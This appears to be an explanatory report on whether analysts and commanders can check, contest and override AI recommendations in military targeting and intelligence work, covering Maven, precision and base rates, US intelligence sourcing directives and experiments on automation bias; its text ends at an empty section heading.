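# Can analysts check and overrule algorithmic recommendations in intelligence and military work?

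## What does it mean to audit, contest and override a recommendation?

A **decision support system** is software that proposes an identification, a ranking, an assessment or a course of action, which a person may accept or reject. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that developers built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Today they find vehicles in drone video, merge many sensor feeds into one map, rank options for a strike and answer analysts' questions in ordinary language. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a briefing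 from the Washington research institute CSIS.

These systems make mistakes, and the people who use them are supposed to catch those mistakes. They also carry the legal burden. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans, not the system, must determine whether an attack is lawful. Whether users can do any of this is a separate question, which is easier to discuss using one case.

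### One vehicle, from camera to commander

In an invented example, a drone films a country road at dusk. One vehicle in the traffic is a well-drilling rig, a lorry with a long steel mast folded along its back, on its way to a farm. Nobody watching knows what it is, and from above the mast looks much like the rails of a rocket launcher.

The process begins with collection, when somebody chooses the height, angle and hour of the drone footage. Those choices limit what anyone can learn later. During the flight, a person who can redirect the drone can still get a second look from the side. After the drone returns, only the existing footage is available.

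The video then passes through an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to sort objects into categories. It computes a score for each category, and if the top score clears a threshold somebody set in advance, the software marks the object. Objects that score below the threshold are not marked. The lorry scores 0.87 for "rocket launcher". This takes a fraction of a second, so no one can usefully step in, but a person could have inspected the training pictures, the threshold and the test results weeks before.

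In the Maven system, a potential target appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. The interface's designers decided whether the score, the time of the frame and the second-best category appear beside it. Users may not all see the same material. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how a US Army corps developed Maven, reports that the system can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or clearance.

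An analyst then looks at the box. She is the first person who can stop the recommendation. She can confirm the label, change it or dismiss it. She can also replay the footage, look for the same lorry on earlier days, or ask whether radar or intercepted signals support the label. How much she can do depends on her time and permissions.

If an analyst confirms the system's output, she writes a report that leaves out some of the detail. A score of 0.87 becomes "probable rocket launcher, moving north". Unless she records the **provenance**, meaning the sources behind the output and their dates, later readers cannot tell whether that phrase rests on one classifier or three independent sources. Errors can spread far once they are in a report. A chatbot's misidentification of a Chinese ship's cargo, for example, nearly led US forces to board the vessel, according to CNN reporting relayed in The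 Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A colleague who doubts the report can **contest** it by lodging a reasoned objection that someone else must answer. There may also be **target vetting**, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate.

Finally, a commander can approve, refuse or send the drone back. But by then the commander's screen may show a new recommendation. CSIS describes how Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and lets the user compare them by time, distance and fuel. A commander using that list is choosing which aircraft to send, and has to remember to ask whether the lorry is a launcher at all.

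### Explanation, check, audit and authority

Calling a recommendation "open to review" can mean at least four things, and any one can be true without the others.

An explanation is an account of why the software produced its output. For the lorry, it might be a heat map of the pixels that raised the score, or a line of text such as "long parallel rails on vehicle bed". Either could describe the computation accurately even though the software misidentified the lorry, which is a drilling rig.

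General research on AI advice supports the distinction between explaining an output and testing it. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language improved participants' overall reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference well within chance. The explanations did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants who used the system's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less. These correlations are small and could run in either direction, since people who distrust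 a system have more reason to look at the evidence.

In a **case-level check**, an analyst examines the evidence for one output before relying on it. The analyst has to compare the output with something else, such as the raw frames, images from an earlier pass or a map of local farms. The **verification cost** is the time and effort needed to find out whether the output is right.

A **system-level audit** examines how the system performs over many cases, including its data, tests and failures. It can reveal facts that no single case shows. Suppose the classifier catches nine launchers in ten and mistakes one other vehicle in fifty for a launcher. If 1,000 vehicles pass along a road and ten of them are launchers, it will flag nine launchers and about twenty other vehicles, so roughly two flags in three are wrong. An audit is also needed to interpret the lorry's score of 0.87, which can't be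 treated as the probability that it is a launcher unless someone has compared such scores with what the vehicles turned out to be.

Probasco recounts that troops working with Maven saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted, and that they could report this to the developers, who improved it. That depended on access. **Audit rights** are the legal, contractual and technical permission to examine a system, its data and its records, and commercial secrecy often restricts them. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that intelligence professionals must understand a tool's training data, biases, confidence levels and failure modes, but acknowledges that this conflicts with companies' wish to protect their intellectual property.

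The fourth thing is authority. Overriding a recommendation means setting it aside and deciding otherwise. The analyst can **override** the label while it is still on her screen. After her report has gone up, she can only contest the label, and the commander has the power to override it. An engineer with complete audit rights may have no say over any strike, and the commander who has full authority over it may never have seen a test result.

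### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Policy documents and company statements often respond to concerns about these systems by promising a "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual scheme: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The first arrangement guarantees only that someone approved the decision, even though it sounds the strictest. The officer who approves the strike on the lorry may have seen only the box, may not know that the classifier performs poorly at dusk, and may have no practical way to refuse.

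Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. They warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. Explanations, checks and audits help meet the knowledge condition, and authority to override helps meet the power condition. A signature on an approval form establishes neither. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control as the real control is lost. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and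 protection to disagree.

Lack of time alone can prevent people from checking a recommendation properly. According to Probasco, US Army leaders hope that firing units will make a thousand decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. The corps in that study ran its targeting cell with roughly twenty people. If they divided a thousand decisions evenly, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it would probably be too short to search through last week's footage when checking the drilling rig.

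Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that placing a person in front of a machine gives false security, but adds that human control can make things worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The value of an override therefore depends on the judgement behind it, and a count of overrides is of little use unless we also know how many were correct.

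### Right and wrong advice, followed or rejected

The standard way to keep track is a table with two rows and two columns.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance: a real launcher, confirmed | Under-reliance: a real launcher, dismissed |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the drilling rig, confirmed as a launcher | Correct override: the drilling rig, dismissed |

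**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, even against other evidence, and it puts cases in the bottom-left cell. **Algorithm aversion**, the rejection of automated advice that deserved to be followed, puts them in the top-right. An analyst can empty either cell by rejecting or accepting every recommendation, but the other cell will then fill up. **Calibrated reliance** means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong, which keeps most cases on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Even then, if labels are right 95 times in 100 and the analyst cannot spot the other five, she will sometimes confirm the wrong label on a drilling rig without being biased.

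Automation bias and aversion are not simple opposites. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, that strong automation bias leaves little room for aversion, but that a person without the bias need not be averse. That person may just be using the tool well.

Researchers also sort the errors by what triggers them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines a **commission error** as acting on wrong automated advice, and an **omission error** as missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A strike on the drilling rig would be a commission error. Suppose a real launcher under trees that evening scored 0.41, so no box appeared and nobody looked. That would be an omission error, but it fits the table only if the missing box counts as advice that nothing is there.

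The table has a more awkward limitation. An analyst who approves every label from a system that is right nine times in ten will be right nine times in ten herself, and she will catch none of its errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that ten of them assessed reliance from overall behaviour of this kind, which cannot separate discernment from mere agreement. Another ten also used the person's judgement before the advice arrived. The cases worth counting are then the ones where that first judgement and the advice differ. Two shares come out of them:

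- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

An analyst who approves every recommendation scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. However, both measures require the analyst's initial judgement, which can't be recorded if the yellow box appears on the screen before the analyst has formed a view.

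After a system correctly identifies a target, the commander must still decide whether to attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants who can lawfully be attacked but miss morally important facts about whether they should be attacked. The table's scores reflect only whether the identification is correct.

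### What different tools put on the screen

How hard it is to fill in that table for a given output depends a great deal on the kind of tool.

Image classifiers are the simplest case. According to Lawfare, at the demonstration that won approval for Project Maven in 2017, the software put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The dot has since become a labelled box, but it is still a short claim about the picture directly underneath. An analyst can check the claim by looking, and disagree with it, provided the picture is good enough and she knows what the object looks like.

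Data-fusion tools combine several sources, and ranking tools put the results in order. Developers hope to turn sensor data into what an ICRC report calls "descriptive analyses and prescriptive courses of action". In a fusion tool, the lorry might appear as a single red icon based on the video, a telephone signal and an informant's tip. To check the icon, the analyst has to open each source, find its date, and work out whether two of them come from the same origin. US Central Command's use of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to an account cited by CSIS. A ranking is also difficult to check because it depends on weights that somebody chose, so third place on a list of forty is not true or false in the way a label is. The list may not show those weights or the candidates it left out.

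Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can mix observation, inference and invention in one paragraph without changing tone, and the sound sentences make a weak one among them look better than it is. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. The two-by-two table also fits written drafts less neatly, because a draft can be accurate but useless. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accordingly refers to advice that is desirable or helpful as well as correct.

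The three kinds of tool also use one another's output. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS described language models that take in thousands of detections from image classifiers and look for patterns over time. An analyst might then read that launcher activity on the northern road has risen since Tuesday. To check this, she would have to find the detections behind the claim, and then the video behind each detection, before she could see that the classifier had mistaken a lorry with a drilling mast for a launcher.

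## What does an analyst need to see in order to check an output?

An analyst who doubts the label on the drilling rig can check it only against what her software lets her see. That can range from the yellow box alone to the pictures the classifier learned from. The table lists nine kinds of access, ordered roughly by how much a system's owner has to open up, and applies each to the lorry on the country road.

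| What the analyst can see | Errors she can find with it | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The output alone | A label that clashes with what she already knows, such as a launcher in the middle of a reservoir | Any plausible mistake, including the drilling rig |
| A confidence figure, with evidence of how often such figures prove right | Weak detections that deserve a second look | A confident mistake about this particular lorry |
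| Provenance and the age of the data | Old footage, or two "sources" that share one origin | A misreading of fresh and genuine footage |
| The underlying image, intercept or document | A wrong label, a bad translation, a summary that goes beyond the text | A decoy, or a launcher that the system never flagged |
| Rejected alternatives | A near tie between "launcher" and "drilling rig" | The right answer, if the system has no category for it |
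| The ability to rerun with changed inputs | A conclusion that hangs on one frame, one source or one choice of words | A mistake that survives every change she tries |
| Logs of past errors | A habit of taking masts for launch rails | New kinds of failure, and old ones that nobody noticed |
| Test results under similar conditions | A high rate of false alarms at dusk | Which of tonight's flags are the false ones |
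| Training data and model internals | A training set with no drilling rigs in it | What is actually on the road |

More access to the system does not always help an analyst check its output. Even someone with the entire training set has to look at the footage to learn what the lorry is, and a sharp picture from the side may be all the analyst needs. Error logs, test results and training data are mainly for auditing the system as a whole, and the analyst may never see them.

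### Looking behind the label

An analyst who sees only the labeled box around an object can check the label only against her own knowledge. If the system labels a drilling rig on a rural road in a war zone as a rocket launcher, she has no reason to reject the label, so she accepts the error.

Dates and origins help an analyst notice when the software read its material correctly but the material was out of date or counted twice. For example, the fusion tool's red icon rests on video, a telephone signal and an informant's tip. If the signal is nine days old, it may belong to a vehicle that has since left, and if the informant was repeating a rumour that began with an earlier report of the same video, the tip adds no evidence. With both problems present, the icon rests on one piece of current evidence, although the screen seemed to show three.

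None of that helps if the video is recent and the classifier misread it. She then has to open the footage and judge the object without relying on the software's description. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) say in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of how UK intelligence bodies should handle AI outputs, that corroborating those outputs manually could wipe out the time the software saves. Even if she opened the footage behind every flag, she would not find the launcher under the trees, because the software never flagged it.

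An analyst can quickly read a list of the labels a classifier rejected. If "drilling rig" came a close second, she knows to look for signs of one. But a classifier can rank only the categories its developers gave it. If they didn't include drilling rigs, the right answer won't be on the list, and the runner-up will be something like "crane".

The analyst can rerun the analysis to see what a conclusion depends on. She can remove the telephone signal and see whether the icon remains, try the classifier on a different frame, or ask a language model the opposite question. If the icon disappears when she removes one weak source, she knows that the conclusion depended on weak evidence. If it remains, the result supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a folded mast looks like launch rails in every frame the drone shot from above.

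Chains of software are even harder to test this way. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model uses another's output. They also describe a feedback loop in which a biased model steers collection towards similarly biased data, then assigns higher confidence to its predictions about those data. An analyst who reran such a system a week later might therefore see its confidence score rise.

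### What "95% accurate" leaves out

An accuracy figure is tempting to display beside the detection box because it takes only a second to read. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real target** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Something else** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
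| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct. The detector misses few targets, but other objects outnumber targets 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces about five false flags for each correct one.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the standard measures. The figures here are for a system that checks 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the system flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of other objects that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, also 95%. *Accuracy* is the share of all objects that it classifies correctly, here 9,500 of 10,000, again 95%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct,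 here 95 of 590, or 16%.

An analyst who reads "95% accurate" may therefore be looking at recall, specificity or accuracy. To judge the flag in front of her she needs precision, and she can't work that out without knowing how rare targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *r* is the recall and *f* is the rate of false alarms among everything else, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

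With *r* at 0.95, *f* at 0.05 and *p* at 0.01, precision is 0.16. If targets are ten times as common, precision rises to 0.68, and it reaches 0.95 only when half of all objects are targets. The detector is identical in all three cases, so an analyst who learned to trust it over a crowded front line could make serious mistakes by trusting it as much over a quiet farming district, where targets are rarer.

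Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when the important thing is rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on these 10,000 objects. Ish and colleagues give the example of a missile warning system at a base that is not under attack most of the time. The system can have high accuracy because it correctly stays silent for many hours, even if it performs poorly during an attack.

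A second source helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the detector but errs independently. It would confirm about 90 of the 95 real targets and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so nearly four in five of the objects that both systems flag would be targets. Requiring both to agree would, however, mean missing about ten targets instead of five. And if the radar also mistakes the folded steel mast for launch rails, both systems will be wrong about the same lorry, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

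### Measuring a system by the analyst's time

Ish and colleagues wanted to measure such systems by their effect on intelligence work. Drawing on the technical and intelligence literature and on informal interviews, they built a simple mathematical model of software that picks out items for an analyst to review. The time she loses to a false alarm is easy to count, but they argue that the harm from a missed item is difficult to estimate defensibly. Their model therefore predicts what share of the useful items she will find for a given amount of reviewing.

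For example, a more cautious detector might find 80 of the 100 targets among the same 10,000 objects and wrongly flag 1% of the other 9,900. It would produce 179 flags and be 98.8% accurate. An analyst with time to check 200 objects could check all 179 and find 80 targets. If she checked a random 200 of the 590 flags from the detector above, she would find about 32. With time to check 600, however, she would find 80 targets using the cautious detector and 95 using the less accurate one.

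Ish and colleagues also conclude, from their own artificial examples, that a less accurate system can be more useful and that which of two systems is better can depend on how much of the output the analyst can review. They find that, under most conditions, the best threshold is the one at which the system marks exactly as many items as the analyst has time to review.

That advice suits an analyst sorting through reports better than one vetting targets. In the model, a false alarm only wastes time, because the analyst looks at the item, sees that it is useless and moves on. But wrongly confirming that the drilling rig is a launcher is a much more serious error than losing time. A threshold based on the analyst's workload also doesn't account for whether the five or twenty targets below it matter more than those above.

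### How far to trust the test results

All these percentages come from tests, so the analyst needs to know how the testers ran them. Ish and colleagues imagine a tank detector that labels 72 of 100 test images correctly. With so few images, several of the right answers could be luck. The true rate might be 67.5%, with a plausible range of 62.5% to 80%. If the system has to recognise ten types of tank and the testers give a 95% range for each, the chance that at least one true rate lies outside its range can be as high as 40%.

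More images narrow the range, but they don't help if they leave out the equipment an analyst needs to identify. The testers may have had no pictures of one model of tank, or an adversary may bring out a new model after the test. Machine-learning models can also get worse with age. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which this happened in 91% of cases, as new data drifted away from the training data.

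For the drilling rig, a useful test would cover dusk, the drone's height and angle, and roads that carry farm machinery. A system could have excellent average accuracy over all hours and places and still perform very badly in those conditions. Even if the test matched the conditions perfectly, the analyst would learn only how many flags to doubt and would still have to work out which ones.

Logs of past errors come from real missions, so they can reveal problems the testers never thought of. If analysts record what each flag turned out to be, they can also calculate precision from the log without guessing how rare targets are. But a log contains only the mistakes somebody noticed. An analyst may discover a false alarm when she examines the flag, whereas a launcher the system never flagged goes unrecorded unless it turns up some other way.

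Training data and model internals are most useful to engineers. An engineer who finds no drilling rigs among the training pictures has a likely reason for the confusion between masts and rails, and can look for other vehicles with the same problem. The analyst on shift has no time for that and would gain more from a one-line warning on her screen that the classifier was not trained on drilling rigs. Hughes and colleagues point to model cards, standard records of a model's training data, limitations and intended use, which could supply such a warning. Experiments can test whether warnings and explanations help people catch errors.

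### What US standards ask of a judgement

Many of these demands are older than the software. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces them to the faulty 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of analysis. That law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

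The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available sources. Its nine tradecraft standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. Analysts must also address their customers' needs, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, make judgements as accurate as they can, and use visual material where it helps.

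A model's score can easily mislead an analyst who has to state a likelihood. Under the rule on uncertainty, analysts must express likelihoods in fixed terms with fixed ranges, such as "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. An analyst who treated the lorry's score of 0.87 as a probability would write "very likely a rocket launcher". If the flag came from the detector with 16% precision, and she knew nothing else about the lorry, the correct term would be "very unlikely" (5–20%).

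ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, meaning how well the evidence and reasoning support a judgement. It bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. The score that software developers call "confidence" is neither of these. An untested score is not a likelihood, and a score can be high even when the only evidence is one blurry frame.

A label also makes it harder to distinguish information from judgement. The footage shows a lorry with a long steel structure on its back, which is information, but calling that structure a set of launch rails is a judgement. The yellow box displays the judgement as though it were part of the picture, so the analyst has to separate the two before she writes her report.

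The companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires analysts to add a numbered citation whenever a specific judgement depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find it. They should cite the most original source they can use, and they must describe anything that bears on a source's quality, such as its age or the possibility of deception. If the source is fleeting, like a chat session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

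Software can provide much of the sourcing an analyst needs. A detector can attach the frame, time and sensor to every box it draws, and a language model can link a sentence to the document it used. Where the footage is available, citing only the detector is not enough, because the footage is the more original source. If a language model writes a sentence from patterns in its training, without retrieving a document, the reader has no source to look up. Saving the chat would preserve the sentence but would not provide evidence for it.

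McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, worked out in theory what a generative tool would need to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. It would have to cite original documents, let analysts reproduce its findings, and mark which words came straight from a source. It would also have to separate facts from interpretation. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside, the tool should give those details rather than just reporting that the suspect drove "evasively". If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

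McMahon says the tool should offer a plausible rival explanation and show why it is weaker. This requirement is harder to check than it looks, because a language model will write a rival explanation whenever it is asked for one, even if that alternative played no part in reaching the judgement. The paper specifies what a tool should do but reports no trials, so it does not show whether any product meets the specification. McMahon also notes that an analyst may not know that an AI tool produced the findings she is working from, a problem that no citation format can fix.

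ODNI has since addressed source tracing in its rules. A standard it signed in December 2024 covers how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of classification models and generative systems, according to Federal News Network. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive issued the following month as ICD 505, requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 where relevant, and to keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. This notice would help with the problem McMahon identified, but agencies can withhold it for operational or security reasons. All three directives appear in an archived copy of ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, which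 carries a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

The sourcing rules in ICD 206 cover only designated types of finished analysis that agencies send to outside readers, so they do not require a citation beside every yellow box on an analyst's targeting screen. In a crisis or during time-sensitive military operations, agencies can issue even a covered product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days, by which time the commander will have decided about the lorry.

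### What reaches the decision-maker

A minister or general who reads the final assessment sees much less than the analyst did. Working with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Hughes and colleagues studied this step for GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the government. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials responded to invented outputs from a plausible classifier.

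The officials scrutinised the classifier's findings much more than they usually would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret, and they wanted evidence from other sources. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to work out why. Only a minority asked for details such as the model's track record or training. Participants with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut others out of parts of it. One of those others said, "I know so little about AI", and did not feel confident enough to decide.

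The sixteen participants knew that researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them more careful than usual. The exercise also explored what made officials comfortable with an output, not whether they could tell a sound output from a faulty one. A technical briefing could raise their confidence in faulty outputs as well as sound ones.

Hughes and colleagues propose giving analysts error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and information on where the model and its training data came from. The analysts would condense these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its historical consistency, and then into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them word the final assessment. The assessment would stay readable for people without technical knowledge, and readers who wanted more detail could ask for it,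 perhaps as a technical annex.

Busy officials need a short summary, but a lot depends on which number it gives as "accuracy". If it gives the overall rate, the detector in the worked example gets a reassuring 95%, and the summary omits the fact that five in six of its flags are wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be a safer choice, provided that somebody measured it where targets were about as rare as they are on the road in question. Without that figure, a decision-maker would have to ask for the annex, and know what to look for in it, to discover that most of the flags were false.

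## Why do people accept wrong recommendations?

The analyst who confirms that the drilling rig is a rocket launcher may have been able to open the footage with one click. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why she might not. She may rely on the label instead of looking for evidence herself, or, after weeks of correct labels, she may have concluded that checking is wasted effort. She may feel that the software shares responsibility for the result. If the label comes with a well-written paragraph, the quality of the writing may persuade her. Or checking may take more time than she has. These explanations predict different behaviour, so experiments can partly distinguish between them, though the experiments here tested students, pilots, doctors and online volunteers rather than intelligence or military staff.

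### The flight-simulator experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

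Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated sessions of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took constant attention, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. On six other occasions, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

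Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one person followed none.

Although the aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and the unaided students to about 84, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpit design. The aid introduced new errors but prevented more ordinary ones, which is an improvement only if the new errors are no more serious than the old.

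Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, screened 13,821 papers from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and kept 74. They report that most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors such systems can introduce.

### Whether people look at the evidence

If advice replaces a person's own search, people with advice should examine less evidence, and the bias should shrink when they are shown the evidence. Skitka tested the second prediction with a written scenario in which 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing, and the students had to choose which engine to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

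On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average answer was 0.01. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had followed wrong instructions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they read the gauges and disbelieved them. That inference is reasonable, but the scenario gave the exact reliability of each source, which a pilot or an analyst rarely knows.

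Lyell and colleagues (2019) have since measured checking directly, in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any medicine in the software's built-in reference, and the researchers told them to trust the reference over any alert that contradicted it.

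The students who used the reference spent 34% of their time in it when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong, and 18% when the alerts were right. Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it than when there was no software, and those who didn't look it up were more likely to prescribe it.

With faulty alerts, 46% of participants missed the dangerous medicine even though they had opened the page that would have exposed it. Without any alerts, 35% did, so much of this was ordinary difficulty in reading and applying a reference. Similarly, a log entry that an analyst opened the footage would not prove that she had compared the mast with a set of launch rails.

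Her own memory might not settle it either. In *Automation bias*, a study of professional pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

### What a reliable aid teaches

People who repeatedly check a good system's recommendations usually find them correct. If they learn from this, they will probably check less after a run of correct advice and more after seeing the system fail.

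*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that is often used to show the danger of accepting wrong recommendations. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

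| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, and experience reduced them without eliminating them. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those ten contributed to the falls. It also compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap is the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions.

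People can follow a system's errors even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

Attention may explain this better than trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete for their attention, as the joystick did in the flight task. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "complacency" is often the wrong word, because many of these errors come from complex reasoning under uncertainty and depend on the case, the person's skills and the computer's design. An analyst who looks away from a dependable classifier to watch something less dependable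 may be using her attention well, even if the classifier then makes a mistake.

More accurate software may make analysts less likely to catch the errors that remain. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong, and the analyst, who checks often, catches 60 of the errors. An improved version gets only 10 wrong, but she now rarely checks and catches just one. She misses 90% of the errors instead of 40%, but the number she misses falls from 40 to 9.

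Even if she stopped checking, only ten errors would get through. The improved classifier would leave more errors than the old one only if she had previously been catching more than 90 in 100. She might catch that many when checks are quick and decisive. When they are difficult, as with a folded mast at dusk, the better classifier will probably reduce the total, but people can't rely on her review to stop the last few errors. Counting errors also ignores how serious each one is, and an improved classifier may remove the harmless ones first.

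### Sharing responsibility with the machine

People put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. If the same happens when people share a task with a computer, those who feel that the computer has taken over some of the responsibility should make the most errors. Holding people accountable for the result should then reduce those errors.

The first prediction held in Skitka's flight task. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). However, they answered this question after the flights, and someone who had relied on the aid for an hour might well describe it that way whatever their reason for relying on it.

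Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Ninety-six students worked in pairs and another 48 worked alone. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch a screen, so the result is stronger evidence about a busy colleague than about a reviewer with no other task.

Evidence conflicts on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. But *Check the box!*, a study of software that helps select job applicants, cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or for accuracy reduced automation bias. Feeling responsible seems to help, but it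 is less clear that a rule or a signature line can create that feeling.

### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

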